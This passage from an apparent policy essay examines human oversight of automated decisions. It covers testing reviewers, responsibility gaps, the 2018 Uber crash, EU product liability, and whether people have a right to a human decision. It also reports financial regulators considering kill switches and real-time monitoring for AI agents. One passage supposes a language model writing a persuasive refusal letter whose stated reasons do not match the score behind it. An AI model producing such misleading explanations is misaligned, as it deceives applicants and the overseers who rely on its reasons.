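| Interpreting the output | AI Act, California | Moderate: the meaning is teachable, the causes may not be |
| Explaining the result | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Large without software that can test changes |
| Detecting anomalies | AI Act | Large in single cases, smaller in aggregate data |
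| Considering facts outside the system | *Tameside*, California's rules for doctors | None |
| Hearing the applicant | GDPR, UK GDPR | None |

A check that requires no computing ability can still take a lot of time. Phoning an employer about a job that ended last week might take 15 minutes, so an official who does this for 20 applicants would spend five hours on it. The agency can pay for more staff time, but it can't hire anyone who will look at 300 variables and see that the score should have been 40.

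Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organisation fails to comply if it cannot explain how a system influenced a decision or accurately give the main reasons. One of the draft's sample notices would tell a tenant that her risk score for property damage was 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. Such a notice is easy to write for a model with two inputs, but with 300 the agency has to choose which reasons to call the main ones, and different explanation methods may identify different reasons. A rule like this gives agencies a reason to use shorter models, as Rudin recommends.

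None of the rules requires the reviewer to be able to compute the machine's result. The AI Act refers to the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and California's rules refer to knowing how to interpret and use an output. The Court of Justice treated a full account of the calculation as a poor explanation. The European guidelines come closest to such a requirement by advising reviewers to consider "all the relevant data." Taken literally, that would be impossible when a system has searched ten million payroll records, but the phrase can sensibly mean the data relevant to the individual applicant.

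Laws that reserve a decision for a doctor, and Colorado's review without AI, require someone who can decide the case herself. Her decision must be competent, but it may differ from the machine's and may be less accurate. Whether the law should accept that loss of accuracy is a separate, moral question.

### How to test compliance

Regulators will have to find out whether an organisation's oversight works. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum compare two approaches in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025). An inspector can work through a checklist, which is cheap, or test empirically whether reviewers catch problems. Empirical testing is expensive and has to suit the workplace. A checklist would record that the benefits official has an override button, a training certificate and written instructions, but she could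 have all three and still approve every refusal without reading it.

Empirical tests also have difficulties. Langer and colleagues point out that standards such as "effective" oversight are hard to define in measurable terms, and that it is unclear when an organisation should repeat a test. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so a reviewer who caught the old ones may miss the new ones. Staff changes and rising workloads may also make an earlier test result out of date.

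Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they often assign people tasks that research suggests people cannot do reliably. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit this justification to public review. An agency would find it hard to produce such evidence for a system that nobody has used yet, though it could test officials on files from closed cases.

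Workers who screen calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that scores each case for risk. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that workers saw with those the tool should have shown. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and family records. An agency that keeps the displayed score, the inputs and the final decision can look for the same pattern after any fault.

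A planned test may need more than 500 files to show whether review helps. Suppose the benefits agency takes closed cases whose true outcome it knows, gives 100 of them wrong outputs and 400 right ones, and mixes them together. Its officials correct 60 of the wrong outputs and change 20 of the right ones to wrong ones. These are the same rates as before, 60 percent and 5 percent. For a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the estimate is therefore that review lowers accuracy by 1.75 percentage points. But the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.1 points, so the test can't rule out that review helps slightly.

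Most of the uncertainty comes from the correct outputs, because the system produces so many of them that a small error in the estimated rate at which officials wrongly change them has a large effect on the result. With 1,600 correct outputs instead of 400, the margin of error falls to about 1.1 points, and the agency can be fairly confident that review is doing harm on average. It would miss this harm if it counted only the errors officials caught. At 12 minutes a file, the larger test takes 340 hours of reading. Ten officials could do it in a little over four days each, but the agency would then learn about the group and little about any one official.

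The agency could use the same closed files to measure how much the score influences officials, which is the concern of both the *SCHUFA* ruling and Colorado's presumption. It would randomly assign officials to see either a high or a low score for the same applicant. If 80 percent refuse when the score is high and 30 percent when it is low, the score changes the outcome in half of the cases. A regulator could learn more from that figure than from a log of how long each file stayed open. The regulator would still need to know how accurate the real scores are, because officials who follow accurate scores may be deciding well even when the law treats the decision as the machine's.

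## Who answers when the reviewer could not have known

Suppose the benefits system gives an applicant 71 points when she should have had 40, because the model gives too much weight to a recent move. Nothing in the file contradicts the score, so the reviewing official follows it and approves a mistaken refusal. Her family then falls behind with the rent and loses its flat.

People normally blame someone for harm only if that person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted differently. The official had the authority to override the refusal, but she had no way of knowing that she should. Her signature is still on the letter, so an applicant who wants someone to answer for the decision will find her name first.

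### The gap and the crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer answers for a machine that fails in normal use, and the operator answers for using it wrongly. Matthias argued that this scheme doesn't fit machines that learn from experience. The manufacturer can't predict what such a machine will do and the operator can't control it, so it may be unfair to blame either.

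One reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use unpredictable things. A dog's owner can't foresee every bite, but she answers for letting the dog off the lead. Likewise, the managers who installed the scoring system knew that nobody could follow its calculations. This reply moves responsibility from the official to people who made an earlier decision. It doesn't close the gap entirely, because the managers may have tested the system carefully and still missed a fault nobody could have foreseen. In that case, it may be right for the agency to compensate the family even though no one deserves blame. Because compensation doesn't always require fault, the gap makes it harder to assign blame than to justify compensating people.

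The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite mistake in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

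In the benefits case, if the agency disciplines the official for an error she couldn't see, it both blames someone who had no real control and leaves the people who could have prevented the error with no reason to change anything.

### Three ways to put a person into a computation

What a reviewer can know depends partly on when she enters the process and what she can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. The program has no access to how the oracle reached that answer.

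Chiodo and colleagues treat the person as the oracle. They don't assume that she is right or even consistent, only that the developers can't predict her answers. If they could, they would write the answers into the program. The researchers distinguish three set-ups, which they illustrate with software that plans a car journey:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the software shows the driver one route, and she can take it or ignore it. She can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect the result.
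- In an *endpoint action*, it shows her several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and her choice is the final result.
- In an *involved interaction*, she types that she wants to visit her sibling, and the software asks when she is travelling, what she has to bring and who is coming along. Each answer can change the next question. The result might be a route, or a suggestion to take the train or to go closer to the sibling's birthday.

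A question counts in this scheme only if its answer can change which results are possible. If a program put twenty questions to the official and ignored her answers, she would still be doing trivial monitoring.

The benefits official performs an endpoint action because she can replace the refusal with a different decision. But if she refuses everyone who scores above 70, one line of code could do her job, and she is again doing only trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the *SCHUFA* case this way, with the lender in the official's place.

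The power to stop a process, though labelled "trivial", is useful because a reviewer only has to recognise that something is wrong to use it. To correct a decision, she also has to work out the right one. Chiodo and colleagues looked at a published list of design patterns for human involvement and found none that let the person abort the task instead of correcting it. Designs that only allow correction require her to be as good at the task as the machine. An official who can't work out what a score should have been may still notice that it doesn't fit the file. She would benefit from a third button, next to "approve" and "override", that sends the case to a colleague with more time.

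The set-ups also differ in what they demand of a person. Suppose the route software needs the driver's preferences on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether she puts speed before fuel economy. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers. If the questions are fixed in advance, answering them is mathematically equivalent to choosing once from a list of all the combinations. She could answer the questions in a few minutes, but reading the list at one option a second would take her 12 days.

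### Whether explanation and responsibility conflict

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible. Each question the program asks shows the person part of what it is doing, so she faces several smaller black boxes instead of one large one. She may also catch a problem early, for example if credit-scoring software asks whether the applicant's postcode is relevant.

Chiodo and colleagues also warn that after a long exchange between a person and a program, it may be impossible to say whose contribution led to the harm, even with a complete log, because the person's answers change what the program does next and the program's questions change how the person sees the case. They conclude that set-ups that make decisions easier to explain unavoidably make responsibility harder to assign.

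They don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and their example of 20 fixed questions suggests that it can be avoided. An investigator with a log of the answers could change one, run the program again and see whether the result changes. Twenty reruns would test each answer separately. This could miss a case in which two wrong answers were each enough to cause the bad result, but the investigator could also run all 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 17 minutes at a thousandth of a second each. The questions therefore make the process easier to explain than a single choice from a list without making the causes harder to trace.

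The trade-off is more plausible when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the official wrongly enters that an applicant lives alone, so the program asks about her rent but not her partner's income. If the investigator corrects that answer, the program asks questions the official never saw. The investigator can look up the partner's income, but she can't know how the official would have answered a question of judgment, such as whether the family was in serious hardship. A long conversation with a language model has many such branches, and the model may also respond differently when the conversation is repeated.

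When an official makes a single choice at the end, it is easy to see who chose, but not whether she had enough control to deserve the blame. An agency may therefore not lose much by giving up this clarity. It can also divide responsibility in advance, so that the official answers for the facts she enters, the developers for how the model weighs them, and her manager for the time she gets. A court can then ask who failed in their duty, which is often easier to establish than whose input had the most influence.

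### Five kinds of failure

One member of Chiodo's team advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022. Developers repeatedly told the adviser that a given problem would be human error and therefore not their responsibility. The team used these conversations, and later the research literature, to divide failures into five classes.

| Class of failure | Example from the benefits office |
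|---|---|
| Machine components | The model gives too much weight to a recent move |
| Process and workflow | The official has three minutes for a file that takes twelve to read |
| Human–machine interface | The screen doesn't show that the payroll data are a month old |
| The person | A tired official approves every refusal |
| Outside circumstances | A minister demands fewer wrong payments and ignores wrong refusals |

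The start-ups were not a representative sample, and the classes overlap, since the workload may be why the official is tired. The classification is still useful as a reminder to look beyond the last person who handled the case. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that didn't specify exactly where the fire was. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The guard made a mistake, but a clearer message or better training might have prevented it.

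### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues classify her role as trivial monitoring, because she could brake or steer but not otherwise change the software's decisions. They take their timeline of the crash from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation.

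| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes | The car had been in self-driving mode since about this point |
| 6 seconds | Vasquez was looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software first detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | It began a controlled slowdown and gave Vasquez her first warning |
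| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took the wheel |

The developers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The warning came too late, since drivers usually need a second or more to brake. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 3.6 metres in 0.2 seconds.

However, Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, without the warning or any understanding of the software. In this respect she had more control than the benefits official, who could not have found the error in the score by studying the file. But Uber had given Vasquez a task that people do badly. It expected her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake while the car drove itself. Fitts and colleagues had warned in 1951 against having people watch machines in case they had to intervene.

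According to Chiodo and colleagues, all five classes of failure contributed. The software misclassified Herzberg, the workflow left no time to react, the set-up allowed the driver, Vasquez, to look at a screen, and she was inattentive. They count the legal aftermath as the fifth failure, writing that criminal and civil liability both fell on Vasquez and that the law did not hold Uber accountable in any way.

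That is true of criminal law but not of compensation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed amount. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The Safety Board identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers. She deserved some of the blame, but the people who had designed her job faced no charges.

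### Holding the reviewer responsible where she had control

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar at Universidad Central del Este, proposes a test for when a reviewer should be liable for negligence. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) carries the abstract of her article, which compares Spanish and French law. She asks whether the person had the practical ability to control the process and whether she used it. Control in this sense has four conditions:

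- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene.

She treats records of what happened as evidence about control, not as a fifth condition.

The benefits official has the power to intervene, and training may give her a working understanding of the system, but with three minutes per file she has little real opportunity to contradict it. It seems best to apply the test to each kind of error separately. If the first page shows that the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name, she had control and is responsible for not catching the mistake. She had no control over a wrong refusal caused by the model giving too much weight to a move, so she is not responsible for it.

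Even if the reviewer was careless, the claimant must show that the carelessness caused the loss. According to Legal Theory Blog, Silva Urdaneta would sometimes allow claims for a lost chance. In French law, for example, a court can award a share of the loss equal to the probability that proper conduct would have prevented it. Suppose a reviewer at a private insurer approves a wrong refusal without reading it, and the customer loses €5,000. If a proper review would have had a 60 percent chance of catching the error, the award would be €3,000.

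Under this rule, an insurer pays less for failing to check a system when the computational gap makes the system harder to check. If even a careful reviewer would have caught the error only 10 percent of the time, the award falls to €500, although the customer lost just as much. A claim against the reviewer's conduct alone would therefore give insurers little reason to choose systems that people can oversee.

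Silva Urdaneta thinks a court should ask who controlled the technical, organisational and decision-making conditions that mattered. Liability wouldn't automatically pass to the organisation or the developer just because the reviewer lacked control. In the benefits case, the court might find that the developer controlled the model's weights and the agency controlled the three minutes. Employers in many countries also have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so a finding against the official may cost the agency more than it costs her. But she could still face discipline or, like Vasquez, prosecution.

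Sometimes a court can't establish whose contribution caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from English cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers exposed by several employers could not prove which one's asbestos had made them ill. The courts let them claim from any employer that had materially increased the risk, and in 2006 the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the exposure. Parliament changed this the same year so that victims could recover full damages from one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.

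Parliament's version would suit an applicant better. She could claim from the agency, which has the records and the contract with the developer, and leave the agency and the developer to argue over their shares. Setting those shares would be difficult, because the relative contributions of a biased model and an overworked official are much harder to measure than years of exposure to asbestos. Some legal scholars also criticise the mesothelioma cases for resting more on public policy than on legal principle.

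### Making the producer pay

The EU's Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly covers software, including AI systems. It lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving fault, but she must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

The directive also helps claimants who can't see inside a product. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the product is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely. The directive's introductory notes add that she doesn't have to explain how an AI system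 works to establish this difficulty. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a hospital's model marks a scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and the patient later learns that she had a tumour. She might show that the model missed similar tumours in many other patients, even if she doesn't know how it analyses an image. The company that produced the model can't reduce what it owes her by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

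The patient still faces the question of what counts as a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a diagnostic model to find every tumour. A producer may also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover the defect. This is a version of "could not have known" for companies, but it is stricter than the test for a reviewer because it depends on what anyone could have discovered.

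The directive would do little for the benefits applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination as such, which are the usual harms when someone is wrongly refused income support, credit or a job. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend mainly on national law.

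No one could rely on the new rules yet on 5 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. The German government, for example, proposed in December 2025 to replace its product liability act of 1989. The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. States have little freedom to depart from the new text, but one permitted difference is whether producers can defend themselves by showing that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Luxembourg denied producers that defence under the old directive, and the new one allows states to keep such rules.

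### Making the institution justify the tool

Liability arises after someone has been harmed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) is more concerned with why agencies adopt bad tools in the first place. He concludes that people can't reliably do what most oversight policies require of them, and argues that the policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable. A legislator who worries about errors or bias hears that a person will make the final decision, and stops asking whether the agency should use the tool at all.

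Washington State allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if those decisions receive meaningful human review. If the review doesn't work, the law still allows the use, but without the protection the review was meant to provide. Vendors and agencies can then blame errors on the junior staff who carried out the legally required review.

Some evidence suggests that involving a person makes automated decisions more acceptable without making them better. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, who found that putting a person in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy. This supports only part of Green's argument, because legislators may behave differently from the participants in an experiment. It is also hard to know which tools agencies would have rejected if no law had offered human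 review as a safeguard.

Green proposes that government agencies justify their algorithms and oversight in public, and that a democratic process approve an algorithm before an agency uses it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want to ban government algorithms or let them run alone. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is unsuited to the decision, adding a reviewer doesn't make it acceptable.

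At the benefits agency, this would mean that the official was no longer expected to discover from single files that the model gives too much weight to a move. The agency's managers would have to look for such faults before the first refusal went out, when they have aggregate data, technical staff and the power to reject the system. If they didn't look, they could hardly claim later that they could not have known about the faults.

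Approval could also weaken accountability. If the system later fails, managers may cite the public's approval, just as they might otherwise have cited the official's signature. A developer may also update the model a month after the hearing. An approval should therefore specify which version it covers, how many errors the agency expects, and who must stop the system if there are more.

### Financial regulators' doubts

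Financial regulators have begun to question human review because banks and trading firms increasingly use AI agents, which carry out a series of actions without waiting for instructions. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference in Portugal that it probably won't be realistic to rely on a person in the loop for everything an agent does. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Breeden also said firms may need more sophisticated accountability frameworks, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

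Part of the problem is the speed of progress. Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change* that the length of the software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. A reviewer trained on last year's system may be checking quite different work this year.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a debate among industry members and academics about whether a human in the loop is enough. One member thought errors may become so hard to detect that firms will have to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs. Some also questioned kill switches, because shutting down one system might block payments elsewhere. These are the members' views, not the Bank's policy.

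If people can't check every action, someone still has to answer for the results. Alexander reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) that officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. The Board's June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), takes the same position. Machines may do most of the monitoring, but firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable.

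The report still considers human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. It also advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything, reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, and have systems monitored by staff who didn't design them. These practices are voluntary. The Board has since published a final version of the report, according to a notice from the Bank of Japan.

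Britain already has a way of assigning this accountability. Under its Senior Managers Regime, financial firms must make named executives responsible for particular areas of the business. The regulator can act against an executive if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority leaves the regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the authority to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

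The executive can decide whether to buy a model, how many people check it, what tests it must pass and when to switch it off, even if she understands its calculations no better than the reviewer does. It is fairer to blame her for neglecting those decisions than to blame a reviewer for missing an error that the file didn't show. This standard is also usefully strict, because not understanding the model doesn't explain why she let the firm use it without tests.

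### The applicant whom the average hides

An accountable executive or a public hearing may still not help a particular applicant. Suppose a democratic process approves the benefits system with an error rate of 5 percent. Its 500 wrong decisions a day are then within the approved rate. The people who approved the system may have been right, but they never reviewed the case of the applicant whose job ended last week.

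According to Green, judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals face two conflicting demands. They have to treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, and respond to each person's circumstances, which requires discretion. An algorithm can apply the same rule to everyone, but it cannot take account of a circumstance that its designers left out. Public review can improve the rule and require the agency to leave room for discretion, but reviewers cannot exercise that discretion in a case nobody has seen yet.

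An appeal to a person can fill part of this gap. The Financial Stability Board counts such appeals as a form of human oversight and gives the example of a customer who challenges a loan refusal. A reviewer on appeal has an advantage over the official who signed the refusal, because the applicant can tell the reviewer what the system got wrong. But many people never appeal. If 100 of the agency's 1,000 daily refusals are wrong and only 5 percent of those applicants appeal, 95 wrong refusals a day will stand.

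The agency can do more for those 95 than the reviewer can. If one appeal reveals that the system gave too much weight to a recent move, the reviewer can correct that refusal, but she cannot find the others. The agency can search its records for everyone it refused after a move, recalculate their scores and pay the people it should have paid, whether or not they complained.

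## Whether the law should insist on a human decision

If repairing a scoring system can help more applicants than reviewing individual files, the law could require a good system and let the agency choose between people and machines. Whether the law should do this depends on whether people are entitled to a human decision even when a machine would make a better one.

### The argument from better decisions

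The argument against such an entitlement has three premises:

1. The state owes people good decisions.
2. Machines make some decisions better than people do.
3. A right to a human decision would cover those decisions too.

It follows that the right can entitle people to a worse decision.

Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The legal scholar Aziz Huq cites this case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which develops the argument in detail.

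All three premises can be challenged. The first leaves open whether a good decision also depends on who makes it. A mob may convict a guilty man, but few people would call that a good decision. The evidence for the second is much stronger for some decisions than for others. The third matters less if the right only lets people opt out of a machine decision, because anyone who then gets a worse decision has chosen it, as a patient may choose a less accurate doctor she trusts. But the choice may also harm other people. An official who spends hours on one file has less time for others, and a defendant whom a judge wrongly releases may hurt someone.

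### Four possible grounds for the right

Huq considers only decisions in which the state gives individuals something or imposes something on them. He thinks a machine is suitable only if the state makes many such decisions, has enough data on past cases and can measure the outcome it wants to predict. Decisions about welfare, bail and hiring can meet these conditions, but most trials and moral questions don't. A machine shouldn't rate teachers, for example, if there is no good measure of what a teacher contributes.

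He also points out that people choose the data and goals of every system, so a right to human involvement at some stage would add nothing. The right would mean something only if it required human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person.

One possible reason for the law to insist on a human decision is accuracy. Huq argues that American law doesn't entitle anyone to a correct decision, only to a process that keeps errors acceptably rare, and that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. It is a serious problem, in his view, if a machine's errors fall mainly on a disadvantaged group. But returning the decisions to officials who make more errors, and may distribute them just as unfairly, would not solve it.

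The right to a human decision might instead protect the interests of the person concerned, who may want to take part in the decision or supply a fact the machine lacks. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq replies that human review may add more errors than it removes. He compares it to American federal sentencing, where the guidelines worked much like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. As he partly concedes, this is clearer evidence of inconsistency than of error, though some studies also found wider racial disparities between similar offenders.

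Huq adds that wealth and education will influence who appeals, so many people in Taylor's position won't, while others with weak cases will. He also says that if the law lists the facts that matter, an applicant's other reasons can't change the result. This last point doesn't fit Taylor's case, because she needed someone to correct a false record, and even a rule with a fixed list of facts gives the wrong answer when one of those facts is wrong. Huq would have the state improve its data, which would help later applicants more than it would help her.

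People may also object to the way a machine decides, because it gives no reasons or treats them as members of a group. Huq answers that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that designers build their reasons into a system before anyone encounters it. Human officials also judge people as members of a group, for example when they distrust applicants without a fixed address.

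Huq sees more force in this objection when the state blames people for something they did. Suppose 90 percent of the tenants in a building have cheated on their benefits, and the agency fines every tenant. An honest tenant pays the same fine as the cheats, so the fine gives her no reason to be honest. Huq thinks this matters little in practice because governments mostly use machines to make predictions. But a finding of benefit fraud is a claim about the past, and Michigan's MiDAS system made tens of thousands of such findings.

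The last possible reason to require a human decision is the effect of machine decisions on society as a whole. If a person has to approve every drone strike, an army may carry out fewer. Machine decisions may also increase the power of governments and large companies, which have the data and the computers. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals can do much about them by each choosing whether to insist on a human decision.

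### What it means for a machine to be well calibrated

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In statistics, a score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose the benefits system estimates each applicant's chance of being ineligible at either 20 or 60 percent, and the agency refuses everyone with the higher score.

The scores could be calibrated in this sense for people with steady jobs and for people with irregular work, and still affect the two groups very differently.

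| | Steady work | Irregular work |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 20 percent | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with a score of 60 percent | 200 | 600 |
| Eligible applicants | 720 | 560 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 80 | 240 |
| Share of eligible applicants refused | 11% | 43% |

An eligible person with irregular work is almost four times as likely to be refused as one with a steady job. The agency could equalise the two rates by refusing only about 156 of the 600 high-scoring applicants with irregular work, chosen at random. But it would then pay some of them while refusing people with steady jobs who had the same score. Huq notes that researchers have proved such a conflict is almost unavoidable, and he treats it as a question of fairness, not accuracy.

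Calibration doesn't make a score useful either. Of these 2,000 applicants, 720 are ineligible, so a system that gave everyone a 36 percent chance of being ineligible would be perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't distinguish between any two applicants.

Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly, for a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets common industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. He acknowledges that someone still has to work out what those values require of an algorithm.

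### From better decisions to machine decisions

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), by the law professor Cary Coglianese, restates Huq's position as a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, at least in some areas. Some people already wait years for an official's decision and then get a perfunctory one. He also mentions eBay's fully automated dispute-resolution system, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

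That is good evidence that people will accept an automated process, but eBay's customers can shop elsewhere. A benefits applicant can't choose another agency, so her continued use of the system would be weak evidence that she found it fair.

Eugene Volokh, another law professor, has proposed evaluating an AI judge by the opinions it produces. The legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026) explains in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that he would compare the machine with the average person it would replace, not the best judge available. This is a fair comparison for an agency choosing between a machine and its current staff. But a well-written opinion can hide a bad decision. A language model could write a persuasive refusal letter for the benefits agency even if the refusal came from a score unrelated to the reasons in the letter.

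### A judge who could stand in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that the people who judge should also be people who could be judged. In their view, this makes judgment a form of self-rule, since a juror who convicts someone of theft could later be tried by a jury that includes that person. They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots are also defendants.

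The benefits official meets this condition, since she could lose her job and need income support herself, but the scoring system does not. A wider computational gap leaves the argument unchanged, because greater accuracy would not make the system capable of needing income support. In their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say the argument would hold even if machines became superior in every utilitarian sense.

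Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which a society with machine judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, if the purpose is to make people careful with power, legislators would have a reason to be careful when approving a system that applies to them too. This reply is strongest if role-reversibility matters only for its effects, and it doesn't answer someone who thinks that being judged by an equal matters in itself.

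The ideal also fits some human decisions badly. A judge with a secure income and citizenship could in theory become a refugee, but this remote possibility may barely affect how she treats an asylum seeker. The ideal fits a jury deciding guilt much better.

### Dignity, reasons, democratic authority and mercy

Huq doubts that human decisions are generally more respectful than machine decisions, though many people feel that a machine decision is an affront to their dignity. An applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, and the stranger may dislike her. He cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

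If dignity means being spared contempt, the size of the computational gap doesn't matter, and some applicants will prefer that a machine decide. A wider gap does strengthen the dignity objection to automated decisions if dignity means being able to answer back, because people can't argue with a calculation they can't follow. But they would be no better off arguing with an official who can't follow it either.

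The demand for reasons also becomes more pressing as calculations get longer, but it is an argument for a human decision only if the official decides on grounds she understands. Signing off on a score calculated from 300 inputs doesn't give her such grounds.

Democratic arguments concern who may use the state's power. Officials get their authority through elections and appointments, and the public has some means of taking it away. Huq also sees possible value in leaving the law partly open so that a person can adapt it to cases lawmakers didn't foresee, though he thinks other institutions could adapt it too. A wider gap in computing ability strengthens the democratic argument, because a fast, cheap system lets a government act against many more people before anyone objects. But elected representatives could respond by controlling the system, without requiring an official to decide every case.

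Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate. A machine with more computing power could apply a longer list of hardship exceptions, but this still wouldn't be mercy, because an applicant who meets an exception gets what the rule gives her, and mercy means giving her something the rule doesn't.

Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right to a human decision. But a person may have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it. The law could entitle a prisoner to put her plea to someone who can grant it but is free to refuse. A stronger objection is that discretion to be merciful also allows decision-makers to favour people they like.

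### Whether "better" can be defined first

People who want the better decision need a way to identify it. Suppose the benefits agency tests its system and its officials on 10,000 old applications whose correct outcomes it now knows. Of the applicants, 9,000 were eligible and 1,000 weren't.

| | System | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants refused | 300 | 100 |
| Ineligible applicants paid | 200 | 700 |
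| Total errors | 500 | 800 |
| Total harm if a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong payment | 1,700 | 1,200 |

The system is better if the goal is to make as few errors as possible, but the officials are better if the goal is mainly to keep eligible families from going without money. Both goals are defensible. The officials rank higher once a wrong refusal counts as more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong payment, and further testing cannot determine whether it should count that much.

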